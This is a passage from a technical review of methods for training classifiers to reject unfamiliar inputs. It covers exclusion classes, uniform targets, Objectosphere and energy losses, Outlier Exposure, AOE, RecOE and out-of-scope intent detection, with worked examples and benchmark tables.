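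With an exclusion class, the loss for a negative example is −log p(K+1). Its gradient is p(i) on each known logit and p(K+1) − 1 on the exclusion logit. The next table compares the two methods for the teapot, with the exclusion logit starting at 0.

| Output | Logit | Gradient with uniform target | Gradient with exclusion class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | +0.60 | +0.92 |
| Dog | 1 | −0.29 | +0.05 |
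| Horse | 0 | −0.32 | +0.02 |
| Exclusion class | 0 | – | −0.98 |

The uniform target and the exclusion class both push the teapot's cat logit down. The uniform target also pushes the dog and horse logits up, although the teapot resembles neither animal, because it only evens out the differences between logits. Its gradients sum to zero across the logits, so it puts no direct pressure on their average. The exclusion class pushes the logit of every known class down and its own up.

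Training with an exclusion class also stops at a different point from training toward a uniform target. If the exclusion logit reaches 14 while the cat logit is still 4, the exclusion class has a probability of 99.995% and the gradient on both logits is close to zero, so the cat logit stays high. A new kind of object that produces the same cat logit but does not trigger the exclusion output will then be classified as a cat. With a uniform target, training continues to adjust the logits until the cat logit is level with the others. This is a reason to expect better results on unknown unknowns, though what the network learns about teapots may not carry over to kettles.

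There is also an argument for an exclusion class. If the negative examples are zebras, the network can learn to link stripes to that class without changing how it uses horse features. With a uniform target, it has to remove the horse logit's lead on zebras while keeping it on horses.

### The Objectosphere loss

Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that networks trained only on known classes tended to produce shorter feature vectors for inputs outside those classes. If the logits have no bias terms, a feature vector of length zero makes all the logits zero and all the softmax outputs equal, which minimizes the Entropic Open-Set loss for negatives. Training with that loss therefore tends to shorten the vectors of negatives further.

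A long feature vector F can also give equal logits. With ten known classes, requiring equal logits restricts F in at most nine directions. In a network with 1,024 features, that leaves at least 1,015 directions in which F can grow without changing any probability. Dhamija and colleagues worried that a small shift away from such a long vector could make the network confident again.

The Objectosphere loss therefore adds a second term that acts on the length of F directly, written ‖F‖:

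- for a known input, λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for a negative example, λ × ‖F‖².

The first term penalises known inputs whose feature vectors are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second penalises negatives for any nonzero length. If ξ is 50, a digit with a vector of length 30 has a penalty of 400λ, and a digit with a vector of length 60 has none. A letter with a vector of length 3 has a penalty of 9λ. The loss for negatives now has its only minimum at the zero vector. Dhamija and colleagues also proposed a score that multiplies the softmax output by the length of F, so an input needs both a clear top class and a long vector to pass.

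Objectosphere loss adds two settings to choose, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing them by training on half of the negative classes and testing on the other half. A larger ξ lengthens the vectors of unknown inputs as well as known ones, according to *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023), so it helps only if it widens the gap between the two.

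The objection that an exclusion class requires all negatives to share one region also seems to apply to the Objectosphere loss, which drives them all towards a single point. Its defenders can reply that training rarely reaches exactly zero, so a short vector may still point towards the class it resembles. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that the loss makes individual unknown classes difficult to separate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sort the rejected inputs later.

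### Correct classification against false acceptance

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to compare the methods. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly (the correct classification rate) against the share of outside inputs that it accepts as a known class (the false positive rate).

Suppose a digit classifier receives 100 digits and 100 letters. At a strict threshold, it accepts 92 digits, labels 90 of them correctly, and accepts 5 letters. This gives a point at 90% correct classification and 5% false positives. At a looser threshold, it might label 96 digits correctly and accept 20 letters. When the threshold is so low that everything passes, the false positive rate is 100% and the correct classification rate equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

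OSCR counts a 4 that the classifier confidently labels "9" as a failure, whereas AUROC counts it as a success because the classifier recognised it as a valid input. The OSCR curve also does not change if the test set contains ten times as many letters from the same source, or if a developer squares all the scores. But it gives no single number for ranking methods, and it may not extend to low false positive rates. For example, if 3% of outside inputs have a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, no threshold can reach a false positive rate of 1% without rejecting everything.

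### From digits to photographs

For their main experiments, Dhamija and colleagues trained the LeNet++ network on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters from the NIST collection as negatives. The network represents each input with only two features, so they could plot every input as a point. They tested it on Devanagari characters, printed letters from NotMNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs.

They then trained a larger network, ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, on CIFAR-10. The negatives came from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The other half served as unseen unknowns, along with images of house numbers. The table gives correct classification rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

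| Known classes | Outside test inputs | Plain softmax | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | NotMNIST | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, unseen half | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

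Plain softmax had no negatives to learn from, so the relevant comparison for the objection is between the background class and the new losses. The new losses do clearly better on Devanagari, and the gap widens at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, where the background class scores 44.0% and the new losses score 87.5% and 91.1%. NotMNIST is a weaker test of unseen categories because it consists of the letters A to J in various typefaces, and the network had already trained on handwritten letters.

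The lengths of the feature vectors fitted the theory. With plain softmax, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. The averages were 50 and 1.5 with the Entropic Open-Set loss, and 77 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. The Objectosphere loss's direct pressure on length therefore added little here. With two features and ten classes, the zero vector is normally the only one that makes all the logits equal, so the Entropic Open-Set loss already pulls negatives towards it. Dhamija and colleagues found that the Entropic Open-Set loss equalled or beat the Objectosphere loss from some random starting points.

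Having only two features also puts a background class at an unusual disadvantage, because the ten digits and the background need separate regions of the same plane. In the plots, most Devanagari characters fell in the background region, but many overlapped the digits, some near the centre and others far out, where confidence is high. A network with hundreds of features has far more room to separate the background from the digits.

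The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. With 1,024 features, the Entropic Open-Set loss beat the background class by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-100, but at a false positive rate of 10% it scored lower, with 58.6% against 60.5%. On house numbers it did worse than plain softmax, which was trained without negative examples, at all four false positive rates that Dhamija and colleagues reported.

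The Objectosphere loss did better, particularly with the score that includes vector length, which reached 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and 54.5% on house numbers. Dhamija and colleagues reported that score only for Objectosphere networks, so some of the gain may come from including length in the score, which a developer could also try with a background class.

### A larger test on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) moved the comparison to full-sized photographs and divided ImageNet classes into known, negative and unseen groups in three ways. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) used the same groups. Günther, who co-invented the two losses, co-wrote both papers. The table gives the 2024 paper's correct classification rates at a false positive rate of 10%,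 with the maximum softmax probability over the known classes as the score.

| Known classes | Outside test images | Plain softmax | Exclusion class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | Negative classes: other four-legged animals | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| All dogs | Unseen classes: vehicles, food, devices | 55.0% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Half of the hunting dogs | Negative classes: other hunting dogs | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
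| Half of the hunting dogs | Unseen classes: other four-legged animals | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Mixed objects and animals | Negative classes: similar mix | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Mixed objects and animals | Unseen classes: similar mix | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

Training with negatives made new photographs from the negative classes much easier to reject, and the Entropic Open-Set loss did best. On unseen classes, the exclusion class barely helped or did harm. The Entropic Open-Set loss still helped when the unseen classes were far from the known ones, as vehicles are from dogs, but its lead over plain softmax shrank to about three percentage points on the other two sets. Palechor and colleagues concluded that neither method was ready for real-world use on those harder sets.

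These figures favour the uniform target, but the comparison is uneven because the two methods weighted negative images differently. To stop the large exclusion class from dominating, Bisgin and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its size. The dog experiment had 69,680 negatives and about 1,000 images of each breed, so a negative image counted roughly a seventieth as much as a dog image. The Entropic Open-Set loss weighted the two equally. Palechor and colleagues, who used the same class weights, suspected that the weights were too drastic and that weighting negatives more heavily might improve the exclusion class.

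Giving the classifier several exclusion outputs would test the one-region objection more directly, because dissimilar inputs could go to different regions. PROSER, one of the methods in Bisgin and colleagues' comparison, does this by taking the highest of several extra logits as the exclusion logit. It makes its negatives by blending the internal features of images from different known classes. Bisgin and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 100 extra outputs on each of nine combinations of dataset and starting network. More than one output worked best in eight of the nine, but because five of the six options had more than one, seven or eight would be expected by chance. The best number ranged from 1 to 100 without a clear pattern, so the results give little evidence that confinement to one region was what limited the exclusion class's performance.

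## 2018–2026: Outlier Exposure and later training targets

When Lee and colleagues used house numbers as the only negatives, their network learned to reject house numbers but little else. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform target but replaced the narrow negatives with a large, varied collection of real images or text. Their method, Outlier Exposure, became the standard baseline for later work on training with negatives.

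### The objective and the outliers

For a valid input, the loss is the usual −log p(y), where y is the correct class. For an outlier, the loss is λ × J, where J is the average of −log p(i) over all known classes, as in the Entropic Open-Set loss. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually trained a classifier normally, then fine-tuned it with outliers mixed in. Their CIFAR networks had 100 normal epochs, or passes through the training data, and 10 with outliers. Their text classifiers had 5 and 2. Training with outliers from the beginning took longer but worked better. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the classification error from 5.16% to 4.26%, whereas fine-tuning raised it slightly, to 5.27%.

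For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Fine-tuning was so short that it often used only about 1% of them, and a fixed set of 50,000 worked almost as well. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) used a cleaned subset of 300,000 images, noting that researchers had stopped using the full collection because it contains biased and offensive images.

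Hendrycks and colleagues kept the auxiliary outliers separate from the test data. They removed every CIFAR picture from the tiny images. For classifiers of larger photographs, they took outliers from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the thousand classes in the standard version. They also chose λ without using the test outliers, relying instead on valid images damaged by shuffling patches, inverting colours or averaging two pictures. Lee and colleagues had tuned their settings on images from each test set, so the Outlier Exposure results are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs.

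Despite this separation, some test inputs may have been known unknowns, belonging to categories the network had seen in training even though it had not trained on those particular pictures. A collection as broad as the tiny images probably includes scenes and textures, which were also among the test categories.

### Results on images and text

In the next table, the false-alarm rate is the share of valid inputs that a classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outside images (FPR95) or 90% of outside texts (FPR90). Both columns use the maximum softmax probability as the score, and each figure averages results over several outside datasets.

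| Known classes | False alarms without negatives | False alarms with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (positive or negative film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

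The image averages include random noise and computer-drawn blobs, which a deployed classifier is less likely to receive than photographs. With these artificial images left out of the averages, Outlier Exposure lowers the CIFAR-100 rate from 70.0% to 53.3%, a smaller improvement than the table shows. It lowers the CIFAR-10 rate from 40.3% to 14.9%.

Outlier Exposure helped least when the outside images closely resembled the known classes. The CIFAR-100 classifier's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 pictures fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. The scene classifier did not improve on 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, where its rate was 87.3% without the method and 87.5% with it. Close resemblance did not always limit the gain this much, since a CIFAR-10 classifier's rate on CIFAR-100 pictures fell from 43.5% to 28.0%.

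The training outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs. Training the house-number classifier with photographs as outliers cut its false-alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. Vasconcelos had found letters much harder to reject, but his negatives were random pixels. He also kept letters that look like digits, such as O, in his test, while Hendrycks and colleagues removed them.

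For text, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia, and the test data included emails, weblogs, restaurant reviews and image descriptions. It also included IMDB film reviews as outside inputs for SST, although SST's classes are positive and negative film reviews. A sentiment classifier could reasonably label an IMDB review, so rejecting one would often be a mistake in practice. The SST result therefore partly measures how well the network recognises the source of a text.

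### Tests of the negatives

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested which properties of the outliers mattered. When they made outliers by adding noise to valid images, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of input.

Images from Lee and colleagues' generator did little better. On CIFAR-10, training with them raised the false-alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, although AUROC improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then reduced the false-alarm rate to 11.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the generator's default settings instead of tuning it for each test set, so it might do better with tuning.

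The variety of the outliers mattered as well as their realism. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most outside inputs with few false alarms. AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely changed it. Thirty classes gave much of the benefit, but the main experiment, which used the tiny images as outliers, reached 90.5%.

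Hendrycks and colleagues had to process the Wikipedia sentences they used as text outliers to look more like the valid text. Otherwise, the network could use an easy cue to separate the two sources. If only the Wikipedia text contained section headings, for example, the network could meet the uniform target by detecting headings, without learning anything about the topic of a sentence. It would then accept an off-topic email that had no headings.

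Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest outside inputs but slightly weakened detection of noise. Some later researchers developed many ways to mine, blend or generate outliers, while others kept the outliers and changed what the network learns from them.

### Other outputs and scores

Once a network has learned to assign equal probability to every class when shown an outlier, its outputs together contain more information than the largest one alone. Hendrycks and colleagues scored each input by J, which depends on all the outputs and is lowest when they are equal. This reduced the false-alarm rate from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365, with no further training.

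"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" also tested calibration, meaning whether a classifier that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Half of the test inputs came from outside the known classes, and any answer to those counted as wrong. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. Part of the remaining gap comes from softmax, because the largest of K probabilities cannot fall below 1/K. Rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) removes this limit, so that 1/3 becomes 0 in a three-class classifier. This reduced the gap to 6.7 points.

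Outlier Exposure also works with models that do not classify, such as PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is, pixel by pixel. After training on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC for telling them apart was only 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it to rate CIFAR-10 images above outliers by a set margin, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

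Hendrycks and colleagues tried Outlier Exposure in classifiers with independent yes/no outputs and in classifiers with a reject class. With yes/no outputs, it raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 97.1%, just below the 97.8% reached with softmax outputs. They wrote that both alternatives were "not as competitive" as ordinary softmax outputs, but they gave no figures for the reject class and did not explain how they trained it, so their remark is weak evidence against an exclusion class. Later studies, including Shah's work on apple leaves, compared an exclusion class with Outlier Exposure directly.

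### Energy instead of equal probabilities

The uniform target evens out the logits but puts no direct pressure on their overall level, which softmax discards anyway. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that depends on that level. The energy of an input is

E = −log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))].

High logits give a low energy, and the system rejects inputs whose energy is too high. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −4.07. For −6, −9 and −10, it is 5.93, although softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number almost the same maximum softmax probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

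The energy score resembles the fixed "none of the above" term that Matan and colleagues added to softmax in 1990. With α set to 0, that term's share of the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−E)), so it ranks inputs in the same order as energy. Matan and colleagues used the term during training, whereas energy can be calculated for any classifier that has already been trained.

Without further training, the energy score does not consistently outperform the maximum softmax probability. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of valid images and measured how many outside images were also accepted. On average, 51.0% were accepted with the maximum softmax probability and 33.0% with energy. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AOE*, using another network and other test sets. On CIFAR-10, energy accepted 61.3% of near and 41.7% of far inputs, compared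 with 48.2% and 31.7% for the maximum softmax probability.

Liu and colleagues also used energy as a training target. They fine-tuned a finished classifier with the usual loss plus 0.1 times two penalties:

- for a valid input, max(0, E − m_in)²
- for an outlier, max(0, m_out − E)².

The first penalty applies when a valid input's energy is above the margin m_in, and the second when an outlier's energy is below the margin m_out. If m_in is −23 and m_out is −5, a valid input with an energy of −20 adds 9 to the loss before weighting, and an outlier with an energy of −11 adds 36. An outlier with an energy of −2 adds nothing.

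Liu and colleagues list margins of −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out in their experimental setup. These appear to be swapped, because valid inputs should have the lower energy. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, restates the rule as an energy of at most m_in for valid inputs and at least m_out for outliers.

The uniform target raises the teapot's dog and horse logits, whereas the energy penalty lowers all three logits in proportion to their probabilities. An exclusion class affects the known logits in almost the same way as the energy penalty, but energy fine-tuning needs no extra output. Energy fine-tuning also does not require equal probabilities, so an outlier can still have a 94% probability of being a cat if all its logits are low. The system therefore has to use energy as its score after this training.

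After energy fine-tuning with tiny images as outliers, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 3.3% of outside images, compared with 8.5% after Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 10.55 percentage points lower than with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure did better in a later comparison with different outliers, reported by Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On CIFAR-10, classifiers accepted 18.2% of outside images after energy fine-tuning and 13.8% after Outlier Exposure. On ImageNet, the figures were 66.9% and 61.9%. Energy fine-tuning requires choosing two margins and a weight, and values that work well for one network and outlier set may not suit another.

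### Softening the uniform target

Tamang and colleagues also widen the confidence gap between valid images and outliers, but they keep softmax. For each training batch, they add a penalty if the valid images' confidence does not exceed the outliers' by at least a chosen margin. The target for outliers is still a uniform distribution over the classes.

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target. Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and an outlier image shows a school bus. The bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the uniform target trains the network to treat all three classes as equally likely. Wan and colleagues call this over-softening and argue that erasing such similarities leaves a smaller margin between valid and outside inputs than the network could otherwise achieve.

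Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) uses a softer version of the network's own prediction as the target. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. If the network gives the bus logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, its probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 2, the target becomes 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, which still ranks truck first. The downward gradient on the truck logit is the prediction minus the target, which is 0.20 here and 0.60 with the uniform target.

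The network learns T during training, within a range from 1 to 10. One part of the loss pushes T up, which brings the target closer to uniform, and another keeps the target close to the current prediction. In Wan and colleagues' tests, T settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell towards the end. They update T either together with the network or in alternating steps, and discard it after training.

AOE mainly slows training toward the equal probabilities that Outlier Exposure uses as its target. Whenever T is above 1, AOE's target is more even than the model's prediction, and the two match only when all the logits are equal. With enough training at such a temperature, the bus would therefore end up with equal probabilities for every class. The prediction still reflects the bus's relation to trucks because AOE pushes the probabilities together more weakly and training stops before they become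 equal.

Wan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it does not show that uniform outputs are harmful. They define the margin as the average maximum softmax probability of valid inputs minus that of outliers. For an outlier, this probability is lowest when all the logits are equal, as the uniform target requires. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the margin, and the term meant to represent over-softening disappears if every outlier has equal logits. Any benefit from avoiding uniform targets would have to come from how the training affects valid inputs or new kinds of outlier, which only experiments can establish.

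The experiments used the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, and each network trained for 100 epochs. The table gives the share of outside images that a network accepts when it accepts 95% of valid ones. ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, and the other 800 supplied the outliers.

| Known classes | Outside images | No negatives | Outlier Exposure | AOE, joint updates | AOE, alternating updates |
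|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

AOE improved on Outlier Exposure in every row, but by less than three percentage points except on far inputs for CIFAR-100. The gains in the paper's abstract are slightly inflated because they use whichever version of AOE did better in each row.

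Other factors may explain the large gain on CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues also trained networks with random soft labels on the outliers, which contain no information about buses and trucks. These networks accepted 50.2% of far inputs, so random labels produced about half of AOE's improvement over Outlier Exposure, although results varied by several points between runs. The choice of network had a larger effect. With a WideResNet instead of the ResNet-18, Outlier Exposure accepted only 36.3% of far inputs and AOE 35.0%.

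Outlier Exposure did well on near inputs for CIFAR-100 and poorly on far ones, the reverse of what one might expect. This is probably partly because the training outliers came from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the near test inputs included other classes from the same collection. The categories did not overlap, but the images had a similar style.

On ImageNet-200, training with outliers hardly helped. For far inputs, an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 88.2% for Outlier Exposure and 89.2% for AOE. T2FNorm, which changes the training but uses no outliers, reached 93.4%. OCL, which uses an exclusion class, accepted fewer outside images than Outlier Exposure in four of the comparison's six rows. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that exclusion classes are generally less competitive.

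Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE depends on outliers that resemble the known classes in some way. If an outlier resembles none of them, the softened target is close to uniform, and AOE has little advantage over Outlier Exposure.

### Comparing two feature subspaces

Shen and colleagues moved the training target from the logits to the feature vector in the preceding layer. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces, one for valid inputs and one for outliers. A subspace is a limited set of directions, such as a flat plane within three-dimensional space. RecOE uses 64 directions for each subspace on CIFAR-10 and 512 on ImageNet.

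RecOE compares an input with a subspace by rebuilding the input's feature vector using only the directions in that subspace. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the remainder. Suppose a feature vector is (0.8, 0.6), the valid subspace is the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. The valid subspace can rebuild the 0.8 but not the 0.6, so its error is 0.36. The outlier subspace has an error of 0.64. The score is the outlier error minus the valid error, which is 0.28 in this example, and a low score marks an input as outside. In practice, RecOE first scales each vector to length 1 and subtracts the average vector of the group it is being compared with.

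Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. One part of the loss reduces each group's error in its own subspace. A second part penalises small errors in the other group's subspace, and a third penalises directions shared by the two subspaces. The usual classification loss keeps the known classes apart. On CIFAR-10, removing the second part raised the share of outside images accepted from 4.4% to 29.2%, while removing the third raised it to 4.8%.

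The next table compares RecOE with Outlier Exposure and Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes, and it needs no outliers or retraining. The acceptance rates are again for a system that accepts 95% of valid images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: outside images accepted | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: outside images accepted | ImageNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
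| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

These gains are much larger than AOE's, and classification accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of Outlier Exposure's. RecOE took 18.4% longer per epoch on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues also tried freezing the network and training only the two subspaces. That version accepted 46.8% of outside images, still fewer than either of the other methods.

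The ImageNet average combines very different results on individual test sets. RecOE accepted 7.9% of images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 50.2%. On textures, RecOE accepted 55.1% and Mahalanobis++ 5.7%. RecOE's outliers came from a larger version of ImageNet that includes many plants and animals, so they may have resembled the iNaturalist images more closely than they resembled the textures.

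Most of RecOE's performance on ImageNet seems to come from its description of valid inputs. A version with only the valid subspace accepted 38.2% of outside images, slightly more than the full method's 36.3%. A version with only the outlier subspace accepted 76.6%. This makes sense if outside inputs differ from one another more than valid inputs do, because no fixed set of directions learned from the outliers can describe them all.

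RecOE's results were less convincing when the valid images and outliers came from the same source. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers. Compared with Outlier Exposure, RecOE accepted fewer outside images at the chosen threshold (63.6% versus 69.2%) but was worse at ranking inputs overall (AUROC of 80.8% versus 85.8%).

Shen and colleagues note that all the known classes share one subspace and that they did not check whether some classes do worse than others. They also offer no theoretical guarantee for outside inputs that differ from the training outliers.

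## 2019–2026: out-of-scope requests in dialogue systems

With Outlier Exposure, text classifiers learned to reject emails, weblogs and restaurant reviews, which differ in style from the text those classifiers were built for. Requests that a virtual assistant cannot handle cannot usually be identified by style, because people phrase them in the same short, informal way as requests it can handle.

### Collecting out-of-scope queries

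Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to test classifiers on out-of-scope requests. Its 150 intents cover ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Crowd workers wrote 100 training queries for each intent, about as many as a team with a small budget could collect.

Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a query for one intent but wrote one that matched none of the 150. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt supplied more than four queries, which kept the collection varied. One example of an out-of-scope query is "how are my sports teams doing".

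Out-of-scope queries take a lot of work to collect because somebody who knows all 150 intents has to check each one. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope.

### Three ways to reject a query

Larson and colleagues compared three methods:

- **A 151st class.** The out-of-scope queries train an exclusion class.
- **A threshold.** The classifier trains only on the 150 intents and rejects a query if its highest probability is too low. The threshold was the one that worked best on validation queries of both kinds.
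- **An in-or-out classifier.** A separate classifier first decides whether a query is in scope, and a second one assigns an intent to the queries that pass.

The table gives results for three of the seven classifiers tested. BERT is a language model that was first trained to predict missing words in text. The perceptron takes ready-made sentence vectors as input, and the convolutional network takes word vectors. Accuracy is the share of in-scope queries that receive the right intent, and recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system rejects.

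| Method | Out-of-scope training data | BERT: accuracy / recall | Perceptron: accuracy / recall | Convolutional network: accuracy / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151st class | 100 queries | 96.9% / 40.3% | 93.5% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 18.9% |
| 151st class | 250 queries | 96.7% / 59.2% | 94.1% / 53.9% | 91.0% / 34.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% / 52.3% | 93.4% / 49.1% | 90.9% / 30.9% |
| In-or-out classifier, 1,000 in-scope queries | 250 queries | 94.4% / 46.5% | 90.1% / 52.8% | 89.8% / 25.6% |
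| In-or-out classifier, 15,000 in-scope queries | 250 queries and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% / 40.4% | 92.9% / 32.4% | 90.1% / 39.7% |

Accuracy stayed high while recall was low because accuracy was measured on in-scope queries and recall on out-of-scope ones. BERT, trained with 100 negative examples in a 151st class, classified about 4,360 of the 4,500 in-scope test queries correctly but assigned 597 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries to in-scope classes. Its accuracy over all 5,500 queries was 86.6%.

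The 151st class had as many training queries as any single intent, but it had to cover a much wider range of requests. Out-of-scope queries may have almost nothing in common, unlike requests to transfer money. The test queries were also written in response to different prompts from the training queries, so recognising the topics of the 100 negatives was little help.

The proportion of negatives also affected recall. When Larson and colleagues halved the in-scope training data and kept the same 100 negatives, recall rose for all seven classifiers with a 151st class, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. Increasing the number of negatives to 250 raised recall more. The highest recall in any of their experiments was 66.0%, from the chatbot toolkit Rasa with 250 negatives.

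Thresholds needed no negative training examples, but they could be unstable. Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when it was trained on half as many in-scope queries.

### Balancing 250 negatives against 15,000 queries

A binary classifier trained on 15,000 in-scope queries and 250 negatives could get 98.4% of its training examples right by labeling everything "in scope". Larson and colleagues tried two ways to correct this imbalance. One cut the in-scope training data to 1,000 queries, fewer than seven per intent. The other kept all 15,000 and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the negatives, making the two groups equal in size.

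Adding Wikipedia sentences led to higher recall than cutting the data for the convolutional network and two other simple classifiers, but lower recall for BERT and the perceptron. Larson and colleagues concluded that the sentences appeared to help overall, although BERT and the perceptron had been the two best classifiers at rejecting out-of-scope queries when the sentences were not added.

A likely reason is that more than 98% of the negatives were now encyclopaedia text, which a classifier can recognise by its style alone. Hendrycks and colleagues had processed their Wikipedia sentences to avoid this shortcut. The comparison also changed the amount of in-scope data, so it does not isolate the effect of the Wikipedia text.

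Recall on CLINC150 has since improved a great deal, to 89.1% for the *Agentic Clustering* classifier described in the first section.

### Making negatives from known intents

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier with an exclusion class on two kinds of substitute for out-of-scope queries instead of collecting real ones (*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*).

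To make hard negatives, they mixed the features of known queries. BERT turns each query into a vector of 768 numbers. If a and b are the vectors of two queries with different intents, the negative is

θ × a + (1 − θ) × b,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a request to transfer money has the features (0.9, 0.1) and a request for a joke has (0.1, 0.9). With θ = 0.5, the mixture is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. No actual sentence needs to correspond to that point, so the method can produce as many negatives as the developer wants at almost no cost.

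The easy negatives, which Zhan and colleagues call open-domain outliers, were about half a million sentences from public datasets of questions and of restaurant and film reviews. Each training batch had roughly one open-domain outlier and four mixtures for every known query, so about five-sixths of the training examples belonged to the exclusion class. The share was under 1% in CLINC150's original experiment with 100 negatives.

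As with any exclusion class, the developer has no threshold to set but does have to choose the share of negatives.

### Testing on hidden intents

Zhan and colleagues trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents and tested on all of them, counting the intents left out of training as out of scope. For CLINC150, they also put all 1,200 original out-of-scope queries in the test set.

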